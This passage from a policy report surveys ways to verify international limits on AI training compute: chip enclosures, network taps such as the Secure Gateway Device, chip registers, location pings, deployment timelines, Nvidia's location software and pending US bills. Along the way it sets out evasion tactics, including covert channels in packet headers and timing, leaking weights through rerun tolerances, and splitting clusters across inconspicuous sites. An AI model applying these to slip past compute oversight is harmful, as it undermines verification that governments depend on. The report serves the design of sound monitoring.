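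Small security processors already come in tamper-responding enclosures, and a US certification scheme, FIPS 140, covers their physical defences. Petrie and Aarne think engineers could adapt these enclosures for AI chips, but the new versions would have to fit much larger hardware and let out far more heat. At least one company, TamperSec, is working on enclosures for AI chips.

It is hard to say whether such an enclosure would withstand an attack by a state's laboratory. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a simple circuit or program meets its specification. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that physical defences are much harder to verify this way, and warns that existing ones may be inadequate for high-stakes international use. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed suitable server enclosures as something engineers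 needed to develop.

Inspections make the task easier, because the enclosure only has to preserve evidence of tampering until someone looks. Shavit expects most attacks on a chip to leave damage that would be almost impossible to hide from an inspector. O'Gara and colleagues, however, say there is a clear limit to how thorough such inspections can be.

The number of inspections needed depends on how reliably inspectors recognise tampering. Suppose an operator owns a million chips and tampers with 29,000 of them, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. A randomly chosen chip then has a 2.9% chance of having been altered. If inspectors always recognise tampering, 102 inspections give them a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If they recognise it only one time in ten, they need about 1,030 inspections for the same chance. If the tampering leaves no trace, inspections can't detect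 it.

Random inspections also work only against large violations. A forbidden training run requires tampering with many chips, but an operator might need to open only a few to copy a single model out of the protected hardware.

Cameras can cover the time between inspections. Data centres already have security cameras, and Baker and colleagues suggest using tamper-evident ones, as the IAEA does, and having inspectors check them on site. Inspectors could also visit during construction to check for hidden rooms. The operator would worry about what inspectors might do inside, so its staff would accompany them at all times, as in nuclear arms control.

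### Was the chip made as designed?

Even a perfect enclosure cannot protect against a hardware Trojan, a secret change made to a chip's circuits before it leaves the factory. According to NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), this risk is greatest in the early stages of design and manufacture.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the ways to attack a chip between its design and the end of production. An attacker could hide something harmful in a block of circuitry that the designer licenses from another company. They could also change the silicon's doping, the traces of other elements that determine how each transistor behaves, which can leave the wiring looking normal. Or they could swap the whole piece of silicon when the factory packages it, and a software update can't undo any of these attacks.

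They conclude that no single countermeasure gives enough protection, and recommend combining several, with the strictest checks on the chips where an attack would do the most damage. They suggest that neutral authorities could carry out the checks. This advice favors separate monitoring devices, because it is easier to apply the strictest checks to simple devices with a published design than to millions of AI chips whose makers keep the designs secret.

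One check is to scan a finished chip and compare it with the published design. Baker and colleagues would scan the monitoring devices and take a random sample of them completely apart, but they list matching a scanned layout to the original design as an open problem. Shavit recommends open-source designs for the part of the chip that holds the keys and checks the firmware. Google's OpenTitan project has produced one such design, and Nvidia, AMD, Google and Microsoft have agreed to adopt another, Caliptra. Anyone can search an open design for backdoors, but inspecting the design doesn't show that the factory followed it.

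Even chips made at home could be compromised. Specialists quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* warn that spies could get into a domestic factory, and that chip designers often know little about the security of the blocks they license. Still, a secret change would be hard to make alone. A person with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing design normally requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail, so many people would know about it.

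### The Secure Gateway Device

Cankaya and colleagues take a different approach and try to avoid needing any processor that both sides trust. Their Secure Gateway Device, which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, is an active tap for the edge of the data centre. Each side supplies some of its parts and watches what the other side's parts do. Traffic leaving the building would go through these steps:

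1. **The two sides generate random numbers together.** Each side's generator picks a number and sends the other a commitment that fixes the number without revealing it. Both then reveal their numbers, and the device compares them bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101. Neither side can control the result as long as the other picked its number at random. The device prepares these numbers in bulk, so no packet has to wait for one.
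2. **The device rewrites the free fields in each packet's headers.** These are fields that the sender can fill in almost as it likes, so they could carry a hidden message. The device replaces them with the shared random numbers, or with zeros where randomness is unnecessary. A fixed public rule for every field would be simpler, but predictable values would help outsiders hijack connections. The device also remembers the original values so that replies reach the right place.
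3. **It evens out the timing.** The device holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also carry a message.
4. **It hashes the contents.** A processor that the verifier trusts computes one hash for each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
5. **The operator's equipment evens out the timing of the hashes.** This prevents the hash processor from sending the verifier a hidden message of its own.

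The two sides check each other through passive splitters. One splitter gives a copy of everything the verifier receives to the operator, which can then recompute the hashes from its own data and confirm that nothing else was added. Another lets the verifier's hash processor check that the operator's timing equipment passed on the hashes unchanged. Both sides can confirm that the device put the agreed random numbers in the headers. Optical isolators let light through in only one direction, so neither side can use its copy to interfere with the signal.

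Incoming traffic goes through the same steps in the other direction. As with other taps, the verifier later checks a random sample of the hashes. If a fraction f of the records is false, the probability that k checks include at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

With 0.1% false records and 3,200 checks, this is

1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 1 − 0.04 = 0.96

The result depends heavily on how much the operator misreports. If only 0.01% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 27% chance of including one, and the verifier needs about 32,000 checks to bring that chance back to 96%. The formula also assumes that every false record fails its check, but a good forgery might pass.

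If each hash covers more data, the verifier has fewer hashes to collect but must redo more work for each check. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 100,000 GPUs could generate 200 million tokens a second. If each token went out in its own packet with its own hash, the verifier would collect 200 petabytes of hashes a year. Hashing packets in groups of 100 would reduce this to 2 petabytes. A single hash for a whole month of traffic would require the verifier to rerun the whole month's work to check it.

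The Secure Gateway Device exists only as a design. A Python simulation of it processed about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a 100-gigabit link. Speed is probably not the main obstacle, because NetWarden, the reprogrammed switch from Rice University, can rewrite headers at 100 gigabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues say specialists in network and physical security still need to try to break the design.

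Like any tap at the edge, even a perfect version would guard only against results leaving the building, not against the computation itself. The design also depends on the monitored links being the only way out, which others would have to ensure.

The largest remaining gap is in the model's own answers. If reruns don't match exactly, the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and an operator could hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, 200,000 busy GPUs could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. That is 400,000 times the 100 bits a second they guessed for tightly restricted traffic. Exact reruns would close most of the gap, so the device's value depends on the accuracy of the reruns that follow it.

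### Keeping weights and customers' data secret

The verifier sees only hashes, but it could guess the data, hash the guess and check whether the two hashes match. If each hash covered one token in a standard format, the verifier could compute the hashes of all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and use them to read every answer.

Longer pieces of text are much harder to guess. Cankaya and colleagues consider a chip as fast as those that mine Bitcoin, which could try about 5.2 × 10^20 hashes in a month. If about 1,000 tokens could plausibly follow each token, there are 1,000^n plausible sequences of n tokens, and the chip could try every sequence of up to about

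log(5.2 × 10^20) ÷ log(1,000) ≈ 6.9 tokens

They therefore suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time, which users would hardly notice, or covering many packets with each hash.

Checking a sample exposes more than a hash does, because the original data and the weights have to go onto the trusted cluster. Baker and colleagues describe how both sides could trust the cluster. The verifier would supply and run the computers, so it could believe the results. The operator would control the room around them, including the cables, radio signals and anything people carry out. The operator would also know which tests the verifier planned to run, so it could check that the output contained only the expected results.

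This is harder if an exact rerun requires the operator's type of chip, because the verifier may suspect that it has a backdoor. The operator could convert its code to run on the verifier's chips, but the results might match only roughly. Emulating the operator's chip in software would avoid the suspect hardware, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that this costs around 10,000 times as much as using the real chip.

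Customers face a different risk, because the operator has to keep their messages for the verifier's checks. Storing the records would cost little for a large data centre. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that hard drives for a year's records from 100,000 GPUs would cost at most about €22.5 million. But some AI services protect their customers by keeping no logs and deleting messages immediately, which they could not do if they had to produce the data a year later. An agreement would need to set a short period for checks, after which the operator could delete its records.

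### Encrypted links

If traffic at the edge is still encrypted when it reaches the device, the operator has to save the keys for later checks. It hands over each key only after the connection has ended, so the verifier can't use it to read live traffic. An operator that chose the keys freely could use them to hide messages, so Cankaya and colleagues suggest generating them jointly, like the random numbers for the headers.

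Confidential computing is harder to reconcile with monitoring because the operator has no keys to save. Leaving the monitored links unencrypted would solve this, but a customer may have chosen confidential computing to stop a dishonest cloud company from reading its data. Cankaya's alternative is an active tap that decrypts and re-encrypts the traffic, which adds complexity and probably some delay.

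A third possibility is to run the verifier's checks inside the protected environment, but the verifier would then have to trust the chip's maker, which rival states may refuse to do. Cankaya argues that taps could replace some of the protection customers lose, since taps record all the data leaving the building and could expose a cloud company that stole from its customers. However, customers would learn of the theft only afterwards, whereas encryption is meant to prevent it.

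### The monitor as a new point of attack

A verifier that wanted to spy through a tap would first have to hide a backdoor in it, or swap it for a fake on the way to the data centre. Cankaya suggests keeping the taps under surveillance from the factory to the rack. A compromised tap would also have to send the secrets out. The operator gets a copy of everything the verifier receives, so it would detect any data added to the hashes when it recomputed them.

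Sabotage is harder to prevent. Unlike a passive tap, the Secure Gateway Device sits directly in the path of the traffic, so a corrupt one could alter commands or files, for example to spoil a training run. The operator could detect this by putting its own splitters before and after the device and comparing the contents. But it couldn't stop the device from cutting the connection. A spare cable around the device would solve this, but the verifier has to forbid any such bypass.

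Baker and colleagues recommend that all parties use the same simple, published design, perhaps one they have developed together. A government that hid a flaw in it would expose its own data centres to the same attack. They also recommend limiting how the devices can communicate, in many cases by keeping them off the internet, so that the verifier could not easily send a command to many of them at once. However, an accidental flaw in a shared design would affect every country that used it.

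Outsiders could also attack the operator's archive, which would hold months of customers' messages in one place. A thief who broke into it could steal those messages without touching the tap.

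## How many chips must be covered, and how long would it take?

Even a device that both sides trust does nothing about a chip that lacks one. Suppose an operator has 10,000 unmonitored H100s running at 40% utilisation. Each performs about 3.46 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so to reach 10^26 FLOP they need

10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 3.46 × 10^19) ≈ 289 days

With 10,000 chips, the operator would pass the EU threshold after 29 days and California's in under ten months. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million, so the operator would be using about one in 2,000. A system that monitored 99.95% of that stock could miss the whole run.

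### What coverage a threshold demands

The same calculation shows how many unmonitored chips a threshold can tolerate. If the threshold is H FLOP and the verifier wants a hidden run to take at least T days, no operator may have more than

H ÷ (3.46 × 10^19 × T)

unmonitored chips. The table sets T at one year and covers the range of limits in proposed international agreements, which runs from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

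| Threshold (FLOP) | Unmonitored H100s that reach it in a year | Coverage needed if one operator held every unmonitored chip |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 79 | 99.9996% |
| 10^25 | 790 | 99.996% |
| 10^26 | 7,900 | 99.96% |
| 10^27 | 79,000 | 99.6% |

The last column is a worst case, because many owners hold the world's unmonitored chips. An owner with 300 H100s would need 26 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The relevant number is the most chips that one party, or several working together, can combine.

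Low-communication training raises that number because the chips no longer have to share a building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that sites with around 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run. Two such sites would supply the 10,000 chips in the example.

### Where the unmonitored chips are

The largest group is the chips already in use, almost none of which have the proposed monitoring hardware. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of these 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that further research could trace most of these but would still leave about a million unaccounted for, 100 times as many as in the example.

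A verifier also needs to locate the chips, and knowing who owns them is not enough to do that. The large data centres that Epoch AI has identified from public sources hold only 15% of the world's frontier chips.

Smuggled chips are harder to count. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure probably comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a median of 466,000 chips and a 90% range of 211,000 to 1.09 million. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000, but in H100-equivalents, which weight each chip by its speed. Epoch AI's median is about 660,000 H100-equivalents, because many of the smuggled chips were faster than an H100.

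Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. First, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, reduced the sum to allow for allegations that might be false, and scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year. The medians were 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, respectively.

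Both methods depend on guesses, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, based partly on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but accepts anything from 10% to 80%. For the same set of known cases, a 10% rate implies eight times as much smuggling as an 80% rate. Evidence about sellers is also thin. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese marketplaces. These implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

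For detecting training, the total number of smuggled chips matters less than how many each operator has. One seller told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Another described an order of 2,000 chips, and that many would need four years to reach 10^26 FLOP. But US prosecutors allege that one scheme involved $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, which Epoch AI converts to about 80,000 chips. If one operator obtained 1% of all smuggled chips, it could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 14 months.

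The trade has continued since the period Epoch AI studied. According to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), US authorities arrested a man in October on charges of sending servers worth over $300 million to China with papers for Malaysia and Singapore.

Smuggling estimates leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that these chips supply two-fifths of China's AI compute. A verifier could monitor them if the host country agreed. The verifier would then have to count them towards the customer's total as well as the owner's.

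*How to Catch a GPU* does not cover consumer graphics cards, but it warns that low-bandwidth training could make them usable for large runs. A company or state could buy the cards itself, and a verifier that tracked only data-centre chips would have no record of the purchase. A run on volunteers' cards would be harder to keep secret, because the volunteers would have to know about it.

An agreement must also cover chips that don't exist yet. For now, a few companies control production. TSMC in Taiwan does most of the advanced packaging, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. *How to Catch a GPU* considers a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today.

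An openly run factory in a country that stays outside the agreement is a more likely gap. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would soon have enough capacity that it would no longer limit Huawei's output of AI chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told ChinaTalk that China had also illicitly made millions of chips at TSMC. But Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, because domestic production is costly and the software is unstable. A monitoring feature in American chips would therefore cover much of China's training at first, but the share covered would shrink as China made more of its own chips.

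Unmonitored chips must be housed in a building, whatever their origin. *How to Catch a GPU* cannot rule out that an operator using active concealment could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

### Chip registers and location checks

A chip register lists each chip's serial number, owner and location, and owners update it whenever a chip moves, changes hands or breaks. New chips could be recorded from the factory onward, through testing, packaging and installation. Chips already in use can be added only if their owners declare them. Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors count the declared chips and install cameras to make sure none leave.

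Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's inventory of its sites found the equivalent of only about 86,000, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI. The difference doesn't prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of those chips reached China. With a register, a regulator could have noticed the gap and asked about it early. Malaysia is moving in this direction. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

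Serial numbers are easy to fake if they are only printed on the case. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a US House committee cites a press investigation which found that smugglers who had been warned of an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines. An inspector therefore has to verify the identity of the chip itself, for example by checking a signature from a key inside it.

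Location verification uses the same kind of key to check a chip remotely. Tavenner describes work by CSET researchers that compared five methods: physical inspections, mailing chips in for inspection, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. A method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and one form of geolocation, ping-based location verification, met all four criteria.

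In the ping-based method, a trusted server sends the chip a request and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the request, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Several servers in different places narrow the area further.

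The operator can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but it can't speed up the signal to make the chip seem closer. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore over fibre. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the policy institute IAPS therefore considers the method harder to fool than GPS. It finds the method much less precise than GPS but precise enough for export controls.

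Location checks based on signal delays are not precise enough to show that a chip is in a monitored building. A state could move 10,000 chips from a declared data centre to a secret one in the next town, and the delays would barely change. The checks therefore help much more against smuggling between distant countries than against hidden training within a single country.

The method also fails if someone extracts the chip's key, because another machine in the permitted country could then answer in its place. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by small physical differences between them instead of stored keys. Their prototype recognised up to 100% of the chips in small tests, which is encouraging but weak evidence of how it would perform on millions.

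The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and in every one, remote pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. They still see serious limitations in pings and recommend inspections as a follow-up. A member of Congress, quoted in Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push*, said the US had only 11 officers overseas checking how buyers use exported goods. With so few inspectors, a list of chips that responded from the wrong place, or stopped responding, would be valuable.

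The CSET researchers expect the checks to provide leads and make smuggling more expensive, but say nobody can know how much smuggling the checks would deter. The checks also don't show what a correctly located chip is computing.

### How long deployment would take

Software and inspections could reach chips already in use fairly soon, while new silicon covers only chips that manufacturers have yet to make.

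| Measure | Estimated time | Chips it could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspections and cameras | Immediately, with access (Scher and Thiergart) | Declared chips |
| Cloud billing records | Available now (Ansari) | Chips at cooperating cloud companies |
| Ping-based location checks in software | "Near future" (IAPS) | Chips that can run the software and keep a key secret |
| Guarantee processor added to existing machines | Under two years to design and test one version, then installation (Scher and Thiergart) | Declared chips in compatible machines |
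| Meter built into the chip | 18 months to four years to develop, then about four years to spread (Ansari) | New chips only |

Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists export checks that governments could choose from and introduce in about a year.

The two-year estimate for the guarantee processor dates from November 2024. Those two years have now passed, and the only known prototype measures power. The estimate hasn't been proved wrong, because it assumed a committed programme and no government has started one. Baker and colleagues give no dates. They agree that taps and sensors could work with existing chips, but they expect operators to be able to get around these devices and on-chip features until researchers make substantial progress.

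*How to Catch a GPU* is more optimistic about declared sites. It treats inspectors, cameras, external measurements and reruns as technically sufficient when combined, because the verifier can, as a fallback, switch off any chips it cannot check. Switching off the chips would stop a forbidden run, but it would also stop work that the agreement was supposed to allow. Ansari considers declared sites the main weakness, because the hardware that a treaty most needs is also the least developed. In *How to Catch a GPU*, the weakest point is the search for hidden sites.

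The two taxonomies also differ about how much time is left. Ansari warns that chip production may spread to more companies and countries in about the time it takes to develop and deploy on-chip meters. *How to Catch a GPU* describes such a spread as unlikely in the coming years. If production stays concentrated, a slow start does less harm, because governments can still require monitoring at the few factories that make the chips.

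Every chip sold before the meter is ready adds to the unmonitored stock. If work began at the end of 2026, Ansari's figures imply widespread coverage between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, unmetered chips might be a small share of the total but still numerous enough to matter. If owners scrapped or surrendered 99.9% of today's 20.2 million chips, the remaining 20,000 could reach 10^26 FLOP in 143 days.

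Falling compute requirements make this worse. If training efficiency kept improving threefold a year, matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP after five and a half years, which nineteen H100s could perform in a year. Few trends hold for that long, but the example suggests that new chips alone would arrive too late to control today's capabilities. A verifier would need retrofitted devices and inspections well before then.

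### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues designed their six layers so that verification need not fail if one layer has a gap. The layers are security features in the chips, network taps, analog sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Once fully developed, each should be enough to verify compliance on its own. Chip features could eventually give the most precise evidence. The three layers that rely on people need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work.

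Independent layers are powerful in combination. If each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, all six together would expose it with probability

1 − 0.5^6 ≈ 98%

An undeclared site has no devices, so only the last three layers remain and the probability of detection falls to 1 − 0.5^3 ≈ 88%. These percentages are illustrative, and the real drop could be larger because the layers are not fully independent. For example, a state that chose its most loyal engineers for a secret project would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews.

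Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to the layers. Images work best for large sites and can be taken without the cooperation of the country being observed. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a satellite image classifier that found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size.

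A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. The operator in the opening example could therefore divide its 10,000 chips among ten ordinary-looking buildings and use low-communication training to train a model across them.

Power records have the same limitation and require help from the utility. A constant 10 MW load could also belong to a paper mill, a smelter or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines identified by the US government. A site drawing 0.1 MW is one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers. Records are more useful for checking a suspicion, for instance when a company that claims to run a warehouse uses as much electricity as a data centre.

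Whistleblowers can reveal a site that looks ordinary from outside. To encourage them, Scher suggests copying a US programme that gives financial whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to people who inform on a government, and to their families. As the number of chips needed falls, projects employ fewer people who might talk, so this evidence also weakens.

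Interviews can expose contradictions between engineers' and officials' accounts, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff. Intelligence agencies could also intercept messages and look for rented chips or unusual hiring. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START protected this kind of monitoring by forbidding each side to interfere with the other's. Scher warns that AI projects are harder to find than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are their only inputs with a notable physical footprint.

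Inspectors must still enter the building to follow up on a tip or a suspicious image. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member state demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state. The host may not refuse, but no state has ever used this right.

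## Would chip makers, AI companies and the public accept monitoring?

A government can order companies on its own territory to admit inspectors or install devices, but lawmakers have to pass the rule first, and chip makers can make that difficult. In 2025, Nvidia led lobbying that got an export bill, the Gain AI Act, removed from the annual US defence legislation, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. A year later, the company was requiring some customers to use monitoring software, though only to show where their chips are.

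### Nvidia's case against built-in controls

Nvidia objected to hardware controls in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025. The company argues that a control built into every chip is a single point of failure, because a hacker or hostile government that learned to use it could attack all the chips at once. It cites the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while giving the government a way to read them. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and users distrusted it because of the government's access.

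Nvidia accepts software that monitors performance or diagnoses faults if the customer knows about it and agrees to it. The company compares a chip with a hardware off-switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

Most of this case is about disabling chips, which a device that detects training does not need to do. The Clipper Chip is also a loose comparison, because it let the government decrypt messages, whereas a signed count of operations or a hash of the weights gives the verifier nothing to decrypt.

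But some of the argument applies to detection. Snapshots and on-chip meters work only if the customer cannot switch them off, so they would fail Nvidia's test of user control. Snapshot firmware also has to read the model's weights, which would make it a valuable target for hackers. Taps and capped links outside the chip avoid both problems and mostly don't need Nvidia's help, except for traffic inside a rack, which passes through Nvidia's switch chips.

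### What Nvidia's location software could show

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for monitoring chips across several data centres, in December 2025. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source program that runs on the customer's servers and sends readings to a cloud service managed by Nvidia. On the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, the tool also uses attestation to confirm that the chip is genuine and its configuration intact. According to *Nvidia закручивает гайки* (2026), it estimates a chip's location from its readings and from network delays. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* notes that the tool has no built-in GPS locator or remote off-switch.

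Customers could at first choose whether to use the tool. By early November 2026, Nvidia required it of cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official partners, who get preferential access to its chips. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require the tool of all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, so that they could prove the identity and location of their chips in government audits. It did not say when the rule would start. At the time, Congress was about to question Nvidia over smuggling, and one of Nvidia's customers, Megaspeed, was under criminal investigation.

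Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence puts a reporting program on the machines. If that program collected the readings that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses often enough, a regulator could try the same method of detecting training without waiting for new chips. Nvidia has not announced any such use.

The tool would also miss most of the runs a regulator cares about. It covers just over 100,000 GPUs, about 0.5% of the world's frontier AI chips, and the new requirement does not apply to American companies. It runs on servers the customer controls, so an operator hiding a run could try to send false readings. This makes it more useful to an honest company that wants to prove where its chips are than to a regulator looking for a secret run.

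### The Chip Security Act and related bills

The US Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require that advanced AI chips sent abroad have a mechanism for tracking their location or monitoring inventories. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods in the draft: inspections, signed statements from companies, and signals from the chips themselves. Chip makers would also have to notify the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

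In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, Nvidia did not comment, and Foster has an interest in making the bill look practical. His account is more believable because Nvidia decided less than three weeks later to require location software.

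The bill has support in both parties, but The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Trump administration had not endorsed it. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee approved attaching it and two related bills to the final defence package. Eastland reports, citing unnamed sources, that his approval was the last one needed. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

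A fourth bill, on renting chips remotely, has made less progress. It passed the House in January 2026 but stalled in the Senate (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*).

| Bill | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips | Cleared for the defence package |
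| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress more say over exports | Cleared for the defence package |
| Match Act | Press US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China | Cleared for the defence package |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department regulate foreign companies' rental of chips abroad | Passed by the House, stalled in the Senate |

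These bills would regulate where chips and chipmaking tools go and who may use them, so none would detect a training run. A chip in Singapore could pass every location check while training a model of any size, and the Chip Security Act would not cover chips that stay in the United States. A Commerce Department rule from November is more relevant because it restricts Chinese companies' remote access to clusters that could train advanced models, but it does not measure what those clusters compute.

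The Chip Security Act could still help indirectly. An inventory of exported chips would supply part of the register needed for random inspections.

### What AI companies have agreed to

An AI company has more to lose from a monitor than a chip maker does, because the monitor would operate while the company trains its most valuable models. The equipment looks affordable, since Cankaya estimates that network taps would add at most about 2% to the cost of a data centre, but delay could matter more. If snapshots slowed a 100-day run by 3%, the company would finish about three days late, a delay that a competitor without monitors would avoid.

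Reliability is another worry. A faulty active tap can cut a link during a training run, and staff would have to explain every false alarm to a regulator.

Secrecy is probably the hardest objection to overcome. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American policy institute, says that AI companies already cannot prevent a well-resourced state from stealing their model weights. The companies therefore have good reason to refuse a device that might help a thief. A limiter that only counts bytes would worry them much less than spot checks that rerun part of the training on another cluster.

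Despite these concerns, AI companies and their staff spoke more favourably about verification in 2026. In July, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development. IFP reports that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would support managing the pace. In September, Anthropic committed to admitting embedded outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

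Neither the letter nor the September pledges commit a company to a hardware monitor. The employees asked the government to act and could not bind their employers. Embedded evaluators could ask engineers about a run and compare its declared size with the company's records, but they would depend on what the company showed them. Anthropic's FlashProve comes closer to technical verification, but it proves inference, not training, and is not a monitor attached to the machines.

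Competition helps explain why a company might support verification and want every developer to install monitors, but refuse to go first. IFP warns that enforcing limits only within the United States could put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones.

Verification could also help companies take steps that none would take alone. In IFP's example, they could show each other that nobody was training frontier models on dangerous virology data, without revealing the rest of their data. Companies that avoid an expensive safety measure for fear of losing ground might adopt it if they could check that their competitors had adopted it too.

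### Who would pay to develop the devices?

Even a willing company would find little to install, because researchers have not yet turned most of the promising technologies into working prototypes. IFP said in August 2026 that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical AI verification. It also found that no organisation was responsible for having the technology ready if a government needed it soon.

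IFP therefore recommends an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for evaluating AI. The consortium would decide which facts about AI workloads it most needs to verify, fund technical teams and give them access to hardware. The price of hardware is a serious obstacle for small research groups, since a modern AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a complete rack over $3 million, and an ideal test cluster perhaps tens of millions.

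Some of the money would fund prizes. For well-defined problems, such as recognising training from a chip's readings, the consortium would publish a target and pay whoever met it. IFP also proposes a larger contest in which each team would receive a cluster of less than one megawatt and design its own verification system. The teams would make mock agreements about how to use their chips, and could win prizes by breaking an agreement undetected or proving that another team had broken one.

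Researchers have so far mostly tested their monitors against disguises they invented themselves, which weakens much of the evidence. This contest would address that weakness and allow larger tests. At about one kilowatt per H100, a cluster of that size could hold almost 1,000 chips, compared with eight in Rahman and Tajdari's largest machines. That is still far fewer than the 29,000 chips in a 100-day run at California's threshold, so success would not show that a monitor worked at full scale.

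IFP's plan next calls for a pilot data centre that would combine the separate parts and show what they cost in operation. IFP also wants DARPA, the military research agency, to fund complete prototypes and the National Science Foundation to fund the underlying science. The precedent is Project Vela, a US programme to check whether the Soviet Union was complying with the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests.

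Philanthropists could start the consortium without the government. IFP thinks government involvement will still be crucial, because competing companies may not cooperate closely without it and the government knows best what an international agreement would have to verify. The bills in the defence package deal with exports and would not create such a consortium.

IFP's best argument for spending the money is that governments may otherwise have only crude options. A reliable agreement today would require large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. A company that dislikes monitors might still prefer them to either.

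### The surveillance objection

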